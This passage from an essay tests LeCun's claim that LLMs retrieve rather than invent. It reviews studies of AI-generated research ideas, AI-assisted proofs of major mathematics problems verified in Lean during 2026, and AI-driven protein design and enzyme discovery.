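|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell far more than scores for the human ones on every measure, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI's ideas also ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that gap could be due to chance. The trial therefore shows that the AI's ideas were initially overrated, not that they were worse than the researchers'.

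Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, found a more specific problem with the novelty scores. They asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written proposals and papers were plagiarised and to look for the sources. Most of the documents came from Si and colleagues' idea generator. The experts found serious borrowing in 18 documents, and the original researchers confirmed it in 12, or 24% of the 50. Seven of the 12 matched earlier work step for step. One of the four examples that Si and colleagues had published proposed a "resonance graph" that was the same as the "weighted adjacency matrix" in an existing paper. Reviewers in the original trial had missed this, and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of the confirmed cases.

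This is the best experimental support for LeCun's remark about retrieval, but it is less conclusive than it looks. With 50 documents, the true rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 37%. The experts were primed to find copying, and in four cases the original authors lowered their scores substantially. Most importantly, Gupta and Pruthi did not put human proposals through the same search. Researchers also reinvent and rename one another's methods, so without that comparison nobody can tell whether 24% is unusual. The AI also read related papers just before writing, so some of the borrowing may have come from them rather than from its training.

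Several 2026 studies have repeated parts of this work. The closest to a replication is *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which also comes near to Wolf's proposed test of hiding recent discoveries from a model. Zhong and colleagues gave six models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared the proposals with papers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another.

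A model could score badly here because it proposed good ideas that nobody else had thought of. To check for this, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers rate 192 documents, half AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without telling them which was which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI's proposals scored 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was 4 points for presentation and 20 for expected success. It was widest for proposals unlike any human paper, which were mostly weaker ideas rather than good ones that people had missed.

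The reviewers were only partly blind, since they identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, though they also wrongly suspected 39% of the human papers. Published papers also have an advantage, because projects that fail often don't become papers. The models were mostly small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, beat the human papers on soundness and contribution, but not on expected success.

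Two of this study's results fit poorly with LeCun's view. Four of the models may have been trained on some of the 2026 papers, but they matched fewer of the papers' ideas than the two that could not have been. If the models were mainly retrieving, one would expect those four to match more. The models' proposals also matched human papers much more often on the problem than on the method for solving it, whereas LeCun thought problem finding was the harder part for LLMs. But human papers also resemble one another more in their problems than in their methods, and the problem finding he and Wolf had in mind was not choosing a problem that many researchers are already working on.

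Smaller studies also suggest that AI ideas sound better than they are. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), experts gave AI research plans 3.57 out of 5 for novelty and 2.80 for feasibility. *HindSight* (2026) reports that the more novel an AI judge considered an idea, the less likely the idea was to match a later paper. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), an expert judged none of 30 AI ideas novel, although the researchers had picked most of them because an AI judge had got them wrong.

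Models do much better when someone else picks the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests them on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI wrote all the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard. The experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach a comparable result, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37 times. An average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

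The problems had clear scores and quick feedback, which suits AI. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, it went from outperforming the experts to underperforming them, though with so few problems this could be chance. They also noticed that models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run.

Jaffe and Sherburn then had another model search the literature to judge how original the solutions were. It found no component new to the literature in any of the 540 AI solutions or in any of the human ones. It classed 72% of the human solutions as new combinations of published methods, 20% as existing recipes with adjusted settings and 8% as published methods with a structural change.

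### How much memory explains

LeCun was right that LLMs have an enormous memory, and it probably explains much of their breadth on exams and some of their apparently new ideas. But it cannot explain perfect scores on new olympiad problems, or how a model works out the rules of a game it has never seen. The work of Ruis and colleagues suggests that a model can remember methods as well as answers, which LeCun's description leaves out, and can apply those methods to problems nobody has solved before. Most of the experts in *TasteVal* also combined known methods, so if that does not count as invention, much professional research doesn't either.

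LeCun's case is stronger on the choice of what to investigate, but the evidence there is also weaker. The trials of ideas used models that were well behind the best of their time or are now two years old, while the highest scores on exams and games come from the newest models. Nobody has yet repeated the trial of Si and colleagues with a leading 2026 model, carried out the model's ideas, and compared them with researchers' best ideas instead of ones they came up with in ten days.

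## Case reports: new results in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of LeCun's claim that LLMs cannot invent solutions to new problems, because there is no published solution to retrieve and a computer can often check a proposed one. The claim fairly described the models that existed when he made it in a March 2025 interview. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, an LLM first solved a somewhat famous problem in May 2026. By that November, AI had helped to settle two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million.

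### From May to December 2026

| 2026 | Who announced it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | OpenAI | Counterexample to the Erdős unit distance conjecture |
| July | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions |
| September | OpenAI | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem |
| 5 October | Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, with a proof from an Anthropic model | Faster methods for 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths |
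| 5–6 October | OpenAI | 706 results released together |
| 20 November | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University | Stronger Navier–Stokes result |
| 20 November | Alpöge, working with Claude | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| 23 November | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Two proofs that VP ≠ VNP |
| 2 December | Anthropic | Counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem |

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. On a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edges has four others at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, each has twelve, because 3² + 4² = 5², and the total rises to about 6n. Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could produce many more pairs than the best grids. Mathematicians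 had failed to settle this for 80 years when OpenAI's system found a counterexample.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to move the points of a space. According to the conjecture, if such a rule never flattens or folds the space near any point (technically, if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere), another polynomial rule can always undo it. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that Alpöge found a counterexample using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public a few weeks earlier. The formula for the counterexample fits in a single post on X.

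This small result is one of the hardest to explain as retrieval. Mathematicians had wanted such a formula since 1939, and people can confirm one with routine algebra, without Lean or any other elaborate checker. If it had already been in a textbook or on a website, somebody would probably have noticed.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. The prize problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed. Real water can't, so if the answer is yes, the equations sometimes stop describing real fluids. OpenAI announced a solution in September, which started an argument about how to divide the credit between people and AI. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper in November showing that the speed can become infinite without any outside force on the fluid. The proof depends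 on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released when they posted the paper.

OpenAI's October release covered so many subjects that mathematicians now call it "The Drop". Hugo Duminil-Copin holds a Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics. Revue21's *Maths et IA* (2026) reports that he cried so hard at the news that he woke his daughter. He told French radio that OpenAI had annihilated his field of research. Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* (2026) reports that some of the papers were wrong and that OpenAI retracted them.

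The first three results in the table had already appeared when Xataka revived LeCun's remark, so the remark was out of date, at least for mathematics.

### How a model works with Lean

Several of these proofs are written as programs in Lean, which a computer can check line by line. Suppose a model is asked to prove that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even. It writes the statement in Lean and proposes as a first step that a = 2r and b = 2s for some whole numbers r and s, since a and b are even. Lean accepts the step and returns what remains to be proved, that 2r + 2s is twice a whole number. The model proposes r + s as that number, and Lean confirms it. If the model had proposed r + 2s, Lean would have returned an error, and the model could have tried something else.

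For a longer proof, the model can write an outline first and mark each gap with "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder. It then fills the gaps one by one, and the proof is complete when no "sorry" is left.

A small part of Lean, the kernel, does the final check using basic logical axioms. Kernels can have bugs, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that some past bugs let people prove that 0 = 1. Hindustan Times explains that programmers guard against bugs by writing versions of the kernel in several languages, since the same mistake is unlikely to occur in all of them. Aaronson also notes that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean proof, though several results without one had failed.

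Lean accepts any valid step, including one that leads nowhere. If a proof takes 100 steps and there are ten valid moves at each step, only one of them useful, Lean would accept any of 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of moves. In these projects the model, not Lean, picked out the useful moves, sometimes with a mathematician's help.

Lean also cannot check whether a statement means what people think it means. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, a page from a collection of formal statements, gives an example. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines one relative of the zeta function as an infinite sum, and Lean assigns the value 0 wherever the sum has no proper value. A careless statement about where this function equals zero would therefore include many points irrelevant to the real problem. Someone who understands the mathematics has to read the statement, though it is usually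 much shorter than the proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 and about 7.8% of those up to a million. One can estimate how many primes there are up to a given number by treating each number x as if it had a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, and adding up the probabilities. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this estimate is never off by much more than the square root of the given number. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

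Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 as a claim about the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex values of s where the sum itself makes no sense. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann thought that all its other zeros had a real part of exactly ½. By October 2026, AI had already proved that their real parts were at most ⅜ away from ½.

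Alpöge worked on the full problem with Claude for about six weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes much of Alpöge's note on who did what. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result, to 16 November.

The proof is based on an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who studied a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it has a tenfold zero at each point, there can be at most ten points. The argument was hard to apply to whole numbers because mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, and nobody knew what it would mean to differentiate a whole number.

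Alpöge had found a simpler problem in which two very different ideas worked well together, and he steered Claude towards a similar situation for the primes. This led them to theta lifts, a standard way to turn one highly symmetric function into another. A chain of theta lifts could imitate the repeated zeros. For primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain √X links long, which Alpöge thought would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert on the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense.

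Levent Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17.4 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof a day later, using several independent checkers. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. The verifiers also had a human-written statement of the hypothesis that could not have been tailored to the proof, because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already described it for Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

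Most of the 17.4 million lines were not new mathematics. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument uses only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools it needs, including many established theories that Mathlib lacked. Claude had done similar work in September, when it spent 11 days translating the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. The length of the Riemann proof is therefore poor evidence of invention. A much shorter version soon appeared.

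On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version with about 300,000 lines, written to be readable, and another with about 76,000. Claude wrote all the code under the researchers' direction. They expanded every definition to make one long, flat proof, looked for shortcuts that the division into files had hidden, and packed the result up again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Volunteers had removed about 8% by deleting only unused code, and their version did not compile.

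Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the main argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes its central idea as a conflict between divisibility and size. For example, a nonzero whole number divisible by 2¹⁰ must be at least 1,024. The proof constructs much more complicated objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be large, and gets the exponent ½ from this conflict.

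Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in March 2026 that a proof would probably require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. According to Rubinstein, the proof links the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions in a way that surprised mathematicians. It thus seems to meet the standard Tao set beforehand, though Alpöge and Claude share the credit for the connection.

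Claude did not need to copy a human proof either. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for almost 12 years and shared an unfinished draft of more than 900 pages with some mathematicians. According to a *New York Times* report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces, he uses a completely different approach. He avoided AI partly because he feared a model might use his ideas without crediting him, a reasonable fear if models retrieve as much as LeCun thinks.

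### 3SUM and shortest paths

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. A straightforward method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two places in a network of n places, and the standard method takes about n³ steps. Many computer scientists assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and they used these assumptions to show that hundreds of other problems could not be solved much faster either.

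In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The improvement has no practical value. For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method adds no overhead, and halving the work would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The result matters because it shows that the assumptions are false, so computer scientists will have to reconsider what they built on them.

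Vassilevska Williams explained in a note that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof and that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it. Their role was almost the opposite of Alpöge's. He chose a direction and then had trouble following the model, while they started with its finished argument and understood it well enough to improve it. LeCun would presumably agree that simplifying and strengthening a proof takes skill, but in this case the model solved the problem and the people with doctorates revised its solution.

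### The invariant subspace problem

The invariant subspace problem is about linear rules that turn one list of numbers into another. When the lists are finite and the numbers complex, every such rule has at least one direction in which it only stretches or shrinks things. The line in that direction is an invariant subspace, because the rule never moves a point off it. The space ℓ² consists of infinite lists of numbers whose squares add up to a finite total. Mathematicians spent decades trying to find out whether every well-behaved rule on ℓ² has some smaller part of the space, other than the single point zero, that it never moves a point out of.

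The answer is no. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines how Claude built a counterexample out of finite blocks, using rules that produce zero when repeated enough times. One rule shifts every entry one place to the right, so that (a, b, c) becomes (0, a, b), then (0, 0, a) and then (0, 0, 0). Each block has invariant subspaces, so the difficulty is to join larger and larger blocks, with small adjustments, so that no invariant subspaces remain in the limit.

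The paper is five pages long. The internal model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three separately written kernels accepted the Lean version. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, the kind that includes ℓ². This matters because mathematicians already had counterexamples in the more general Banach spaces, and a model could have retrieved one of those.

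Claude may well have borrowed techniques from the older counterexamples. But Per Enflo, who found the first of them, had argued in a 2023 preprint that the answer was yes in Hilbert spaces. A model that only repeated the recent literature would have been more likely to get the answer wrong.

People contributed even less to the proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture compares two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out that both have more than six billion terms for a 13-by-13 table. A shortcut gives the determinant in only a few thousand steps at that size. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications,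 and the new proofs confirm it. Anthropic released its 70-page proof with documentation stating that no human mathematician had checked it.

OpenAI released its own proof about six hours later. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that the two proofs differ in approach and in some of their parts, which makes it less likely that both models were repeating one overlooked paper. A day later OpenAI released nine more papers. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. One result determines exactly how the computation needed to multiply two large matrices grows with their size, a question open since 1969.

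### What the models retrieved, solved and chose

| Problem | Who posed it | Who found the argument | Who worked on it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, in 1859 | Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps | Sernau's team and Claude shortened the code. Rubinstein and others are explaining it |
| 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths | Computer scientists | An Anthropic model | Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it |
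| VP ≠ VNP | Valiant, in 1979 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, separately | Mathematicians are still studying both proofs |
| Invariant subspace problem | Mathematicians, decades ago | An Anthropic model | Anthropic's researchers improved the presentation |

The models retrieved a great deal. The Riemann proof uses theta lifts, elliptic curves and an idea of Stepanov's, all of which were already in the literature. In Mint's *Zero-sum game*, the retired Cambridge mathematician Keith Carne says a computer has an advantage because it can compare how 20 different mathematicians looked at a problem. Patel had asked why AI made no discoveries in this way, but it now makes them in mathematics.

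AI results can also start from a human discovery. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* retells Tao's story about Stadlmann, a young mathematician who published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers. Within days, several AI companies had announced numerically stronger results. Tao was relieved that she had published first. Quickly improving a published result is a much smaller achievement than discovering it, and some of the hundreds of results from 2026 may be quick improvements like these.

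Models found the invariant subspace and VP ≠ VNP proofs with no existing solution to retrieve or improve. That is problem solving in LeCun's sense, and it refutes his claim that LLMs cannot do it. He could still say that these systems aren't pure LLMs. This defence is strongest for a large system built around a checker and weakest for the Jacobian counterexample, which came from a model on sale to the public.

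None of these results is good evidence that AI can find problems, because every question in the table came from people. Claude (2026), an August paper on the zeros of the zeta function that names the model as its author, credits Claude with the argument and the verification but says that an Anthropic employee, Jarred Sumner, posed the problem and guided the investigation. In Nautilus, a mathematician with 45 years' experience gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics that made MRI scans much faster. Its inventors had to ask the right questions, and he thinks current models would not have known how to do that.

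The companies had little reason to let their models choose their own problems. Solving a famous old problem impresses investors and rival laboratories, whereas it takes years to recognize that a new question is a good one. The results therefore leave LeCun's view of problem finding largely untested.

### Parrots, jockeys and guidance

Aaronson's title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, makes fun of "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase that described LLMs as programs that repeat plausible text without understanding it. The proof is a good answer to the crude version of that view, because text that merely sounds like mathematics does not pass a proof checker.

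Gary Marcus responded on 22 November by stressing how much human guidance had gone into the Riemann proof. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University made the point more kindly, comparing Alpöge to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". The comparison is fair to Alpöge, who chose an approach few people could have thought of. We can infer little from his success about what Claude would have done if someone had simply asked it to prove the hypothesis.

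The same objection is much weaker against the later results. According to Anthropic's accounts, its models found the arguments for VP ≠ VNP and the invariant subspace problem, and nobody there reported steering them towards a particular idea. As with OpenAI's October results, outsiders can't tell how often the models failed first, and someone must at least have chosen the problem and decided to keep going.

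LeCun has said little about the proofs themselves. In the 22 November post that NDTV quotes, he pointed to cars and robots to mock the idea that the proofs amount to superintelligence. He did not dispute the Riemann proof or suggest that Claude had retrieved it. This fits the exception he had already made for mathematics and programming.

### Does a proof have to make sense to people?

Some of the strongest objections come from mathematicians who accept that the results are correct. In September 2026, before the October release, 25 Fields medallists signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They granted that AI could now solve major problems. But they said that solving problems was only a stand-in for the real goal of understanding, and that companies were harming the field by using famous problems as a benchmark. Their concession is better evidence of what AI can do than a company's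 announcement, because the signatories wished the companies would behave differently.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026) go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof, in the sense mathematicians care about, must be intelligible and shareable. A reader can in principle check an ordinary proof and see why the theorem is true without relying on anyone's word, but someone who accepts 17 million lines of code because a program approved them is relying on the program. De Toffoli and Duede admit that ordinary proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, but say mathematicians trust them because other people can follow the ideas and repair the gaps.

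This describes well what was missing on 20 November. Brian Conrad of Stanford University, Masullo's thesis adviser, called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. James Maynard of the University of Oxford, another Fields medallist, was 98 or 99% sure the proof was right but said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true.

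Still, whether people understand a proof has no bearing on whether a model retrieved it, and Claude could have solved a problem even if nobody could follow the solution. The lack of understanding may also be temporary. Within ten days of the announcement, mathematicians had Rubinstein's 15 steps and two AI-assisted explanations in ordinary mathematical language, one of 1,155 pages and the other of 1,687. A determined specialist can work through them.

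Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge with an image borrowed from a colleague, Daniel Litt, in which Alpöge had gone into a library of every possible book and taken the one with the proof off the shelf. This is almost the opposite of retrieval, because nearly all the books in such a library are nonsense and there is no useful catalogue, so finding the right one is as hard as writing it. Calegari tells his students that the goal is understanding, and he thinks mathematicians' work on the hypothesis can begin with the announcement.

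The Clay Institute has not decided whether the proof qualifies for its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

### Fields without a proof checker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about advanced AI for decades, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof will make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including research on AI itself. Understanding AI suggests instead that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, so an AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

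A checker like Lean helps at three stages. During training, it supplies rewards without anyone marking the answers. While the model is working on a problem, it catches mistakes early. At the end, it gives other people a reason to believe the result. A model used in biology has no equivalent at the last two stages. But Amodei is betting that habits learned on proofs, such as noticing a contradiction and going back, carry over to other work. If they do, the biology model could still benefit from the first stage.

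Some of the papers OpenAI released in October without Lean proofs turned out to be wrong, even though a careful reader can in principle find every mistake in mathematics. In medicine or materials science, no amount of careful reading may be enough to find a mistake. Hindustan Times notes that software cannot certify an answer in those fields, so a gap between having an answer and understanding it will be harder to manage.

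People can sometimes do the checking instead, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did when they worked through the model's argument. They could do this because the written argument contained everything they needed. When a model proposes a new drug, an expert can judge whether the reasoning is sensible, but someone still has to give the drug to patients to find out whether it works.

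## Case reports: biology, chemistry and other laboratory science

Biology and medicine come first among the benefits Amodei expects from a country of geniuses. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he guesses that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Experiments in these fields often take weeks or longer, so both the geniuses and anyone judging them would have to wait for results.

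### What intelligence can speed up

Amodei rejects the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days. He also rejects the idea that it would add very little because progress depends on data and on society. He borrows a way of thinking from economics. An air force with too few planes gains little from another pilot, and in the same way a field may gain little from smarter researchers if it is short of something else. He calls the gain from extra intelligence the "marginal returns to intelligence", and he lists five things that can limit it:

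- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells can take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies of people often take years.
- **The need for data.** Biologists have plenty of measurements, but few that separate one cause from thousands of others.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** The chemistry of the body has so many connected parts that it is hard to predict what changing one of them will do.
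- **Human constraints.** These include the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence can change them.

He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces an experiment on animals.

His optimism depends on two beliefs about biology: that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress, and that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. He points out that the same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. But scientists who have made one great discovery also attract more money and better students, which would help them make another. He also argues that many discoveries could have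 come years earlier, but his example, CRISPR, relies on the same mistaken dates that Wolf gave.

Faster thinking could not produce a tenfold gain alone. If AI does a share p of a project's work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. If thinking takes half the time and AI does it 100 times as fast, the project finishes only about twice as fast. For a tenfold gain, thinking would have to take up 91% of the time at the start. Amodei is therefore counting on running many projects at once and on choosing experiments that are more likely to work. He believes that most big discoveries don't depend on one another, which would make this possible, but ten times as many projects would also need many more laboratories.

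Some readers on the forum LessWrong thought Amodei's essay was too cautious, because they expected AI to keep improving after it became a little smarter than people. Amodei had already addressed this in a footnote, where he wrote that AI will keep getting smarter but that other limits will eventually matter more.

### LLMs and specialised models

AlphaFold, the most famous AI success in biology, is little help in judging LeCun's claim, which is about LLMs. Google DeepMind's system predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, and it won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to specialised data that scientists had collected over decades. AlphaFold can't read a paper or suggest an experiment. The same distinction applies to the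 AI that Nahas (2026) describes in *Scientists infected a 'vagina on a chip' with gonorrhea*. Researchers trained it to pick an antibiotic from 6 million molecules, and the drug cured an infection in a laboratory model of human tissue.

Amodei cites AlphaFold as a proof of principle, though he admits it is a narrow tool. LeCun could just as easily cite it, since its designers built it for one purpose and did not train it on text.

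The distinction is harder to draw when an LLM operates specialised models as tools. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins, expects AI in biology to have three layers: a general model that plans the work, specialised models that design and predict molecules, and an automated laboratory that makes and measures them.

### New proteins

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes one of the best-documented cases, an attempt to have Claude design minibinders, small proteins that bind to a larger target protein, as many drugs do. Anthropic's staff chose the targets, wrote a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on protein design, and left Claude to work for one or two days at a time. Claude decided where on each target a binder should attach, ran publicly available specialised models to generate candidates, and picked the most promising. Adaptyv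 Bio and Twist Bioscience then made the proteins and tested them.

Of Claude's 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their targets, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical campaign. Claude succeeded with 14 of the 15 targets. A laboratory has to make about eight designs for each one that works at a success rate of 12.5%, but fewer than four at Claude's rate. This is a small example of what Amodei hopes for, since better choices made some of the slow experiments unnecessary.

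The results were uneven. Of the model Mythos Preview's designs for a protein called RBX1, 40% bound to it, compared with 3.7% of the entries in an earlier competition. Its top-ranked design also bound more tightly than the competition's winner. But Mythos Preview failed completely against TNFα, a target of several important drugs. Opus 4.8, a generally weaker model, succeeded, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Maltose-binding protein has a smooth surface with little to hold on to, and none of the 90 designs for it definitely worked.

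Claude could not have looked up these proteins, because it had to check that each design was original. Anthropic also included targets from recent competitions to reduce the chance that successful designs were in the training data. In LeCun's terms this is problem solving, but people posed the problem and supplied much of the method, and specialised models generated the protein shapes. Anthropic compared Claude with competition entrants and with published success rates, rather than with experts who had the same tools, instructions and computing time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from Claude's judgment. When Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, its success rate rose from 26.7% to 35.1%, but it could also use two to three times as much computing per target.

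A second test in the same article is closer to what AI companies mean by PhD-level help. Claude Opus 5 was given a laboratory's raw measurements of a chemical to interpret. It finished in 23 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. It also suggested a follow-up test with heavy water, not knowing that the laboratory had already run one. Claude at first misread the results of that test, but noticed and corrected its mistake. The work covered one routine sample and didn't require inventing anything new, but many people who consult a chemist don't need new inventions.

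### ART, a disputed discovery

Anthropic made a much bigger claim on 23 September 2026, a week before Xataka revived LeCun's remarks. Its researchers had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, narrowed them to about 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on the best 20.

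In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. It saw that the repeats resembled those in CRISPR, counted them, measured the gaps and searched the literature for an earlier description. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. Its scientists then found in the laboratory that cells copy the repeats into distinct short RNAs, so ART might work somewhat like CRISPR.

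Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) acknowledges that nobody knows what ART does, but Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic suspected it "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". He was more careful at the UN Security Council the same day, where he called the finding "preliminary", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

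The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so Anthropic claims only the repeats and a partner protein as new. Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen told reporters that his unpublished doctoral research described essentially the same finding and that he had shared drafts of his dissertation with Claude (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

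If Anthropic had trained Claude on those drafts, the discovery would be a very good example of retrieval. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic says it did not train the model on users' conversations, and that there is no established evidence that it used his work. Mestre thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists guided the search more than they have said. If neither suspicion is right, Claude and Mestre made the discovery independently. Mestre would deserve credit for finding it first, but Claude would still have found something no publication described.

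Other biologists objected that Claude had done the easy part. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, mentions a widely shared post arguing that the real discovery is working out what a strange cluster of genes and repeats does. The history of CRISPR supports this, since researchers took 20 years to get from noticing its repeats to showing what they were for.

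ART still comes closest of these cases to problem finding. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told Scripps News that Claude had to use its own judgment about what was interesting, which he called "a real shift" from being told to analyse a dataset. But Anthropic's scientists had already chosen the family of enzymes, and Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The agent also had an easy reason to find the repeats interesting, since they looked like those behind a Nobel Prize, whereas Wolf was asking for a model that sees the importance of something everyone else overlooks.

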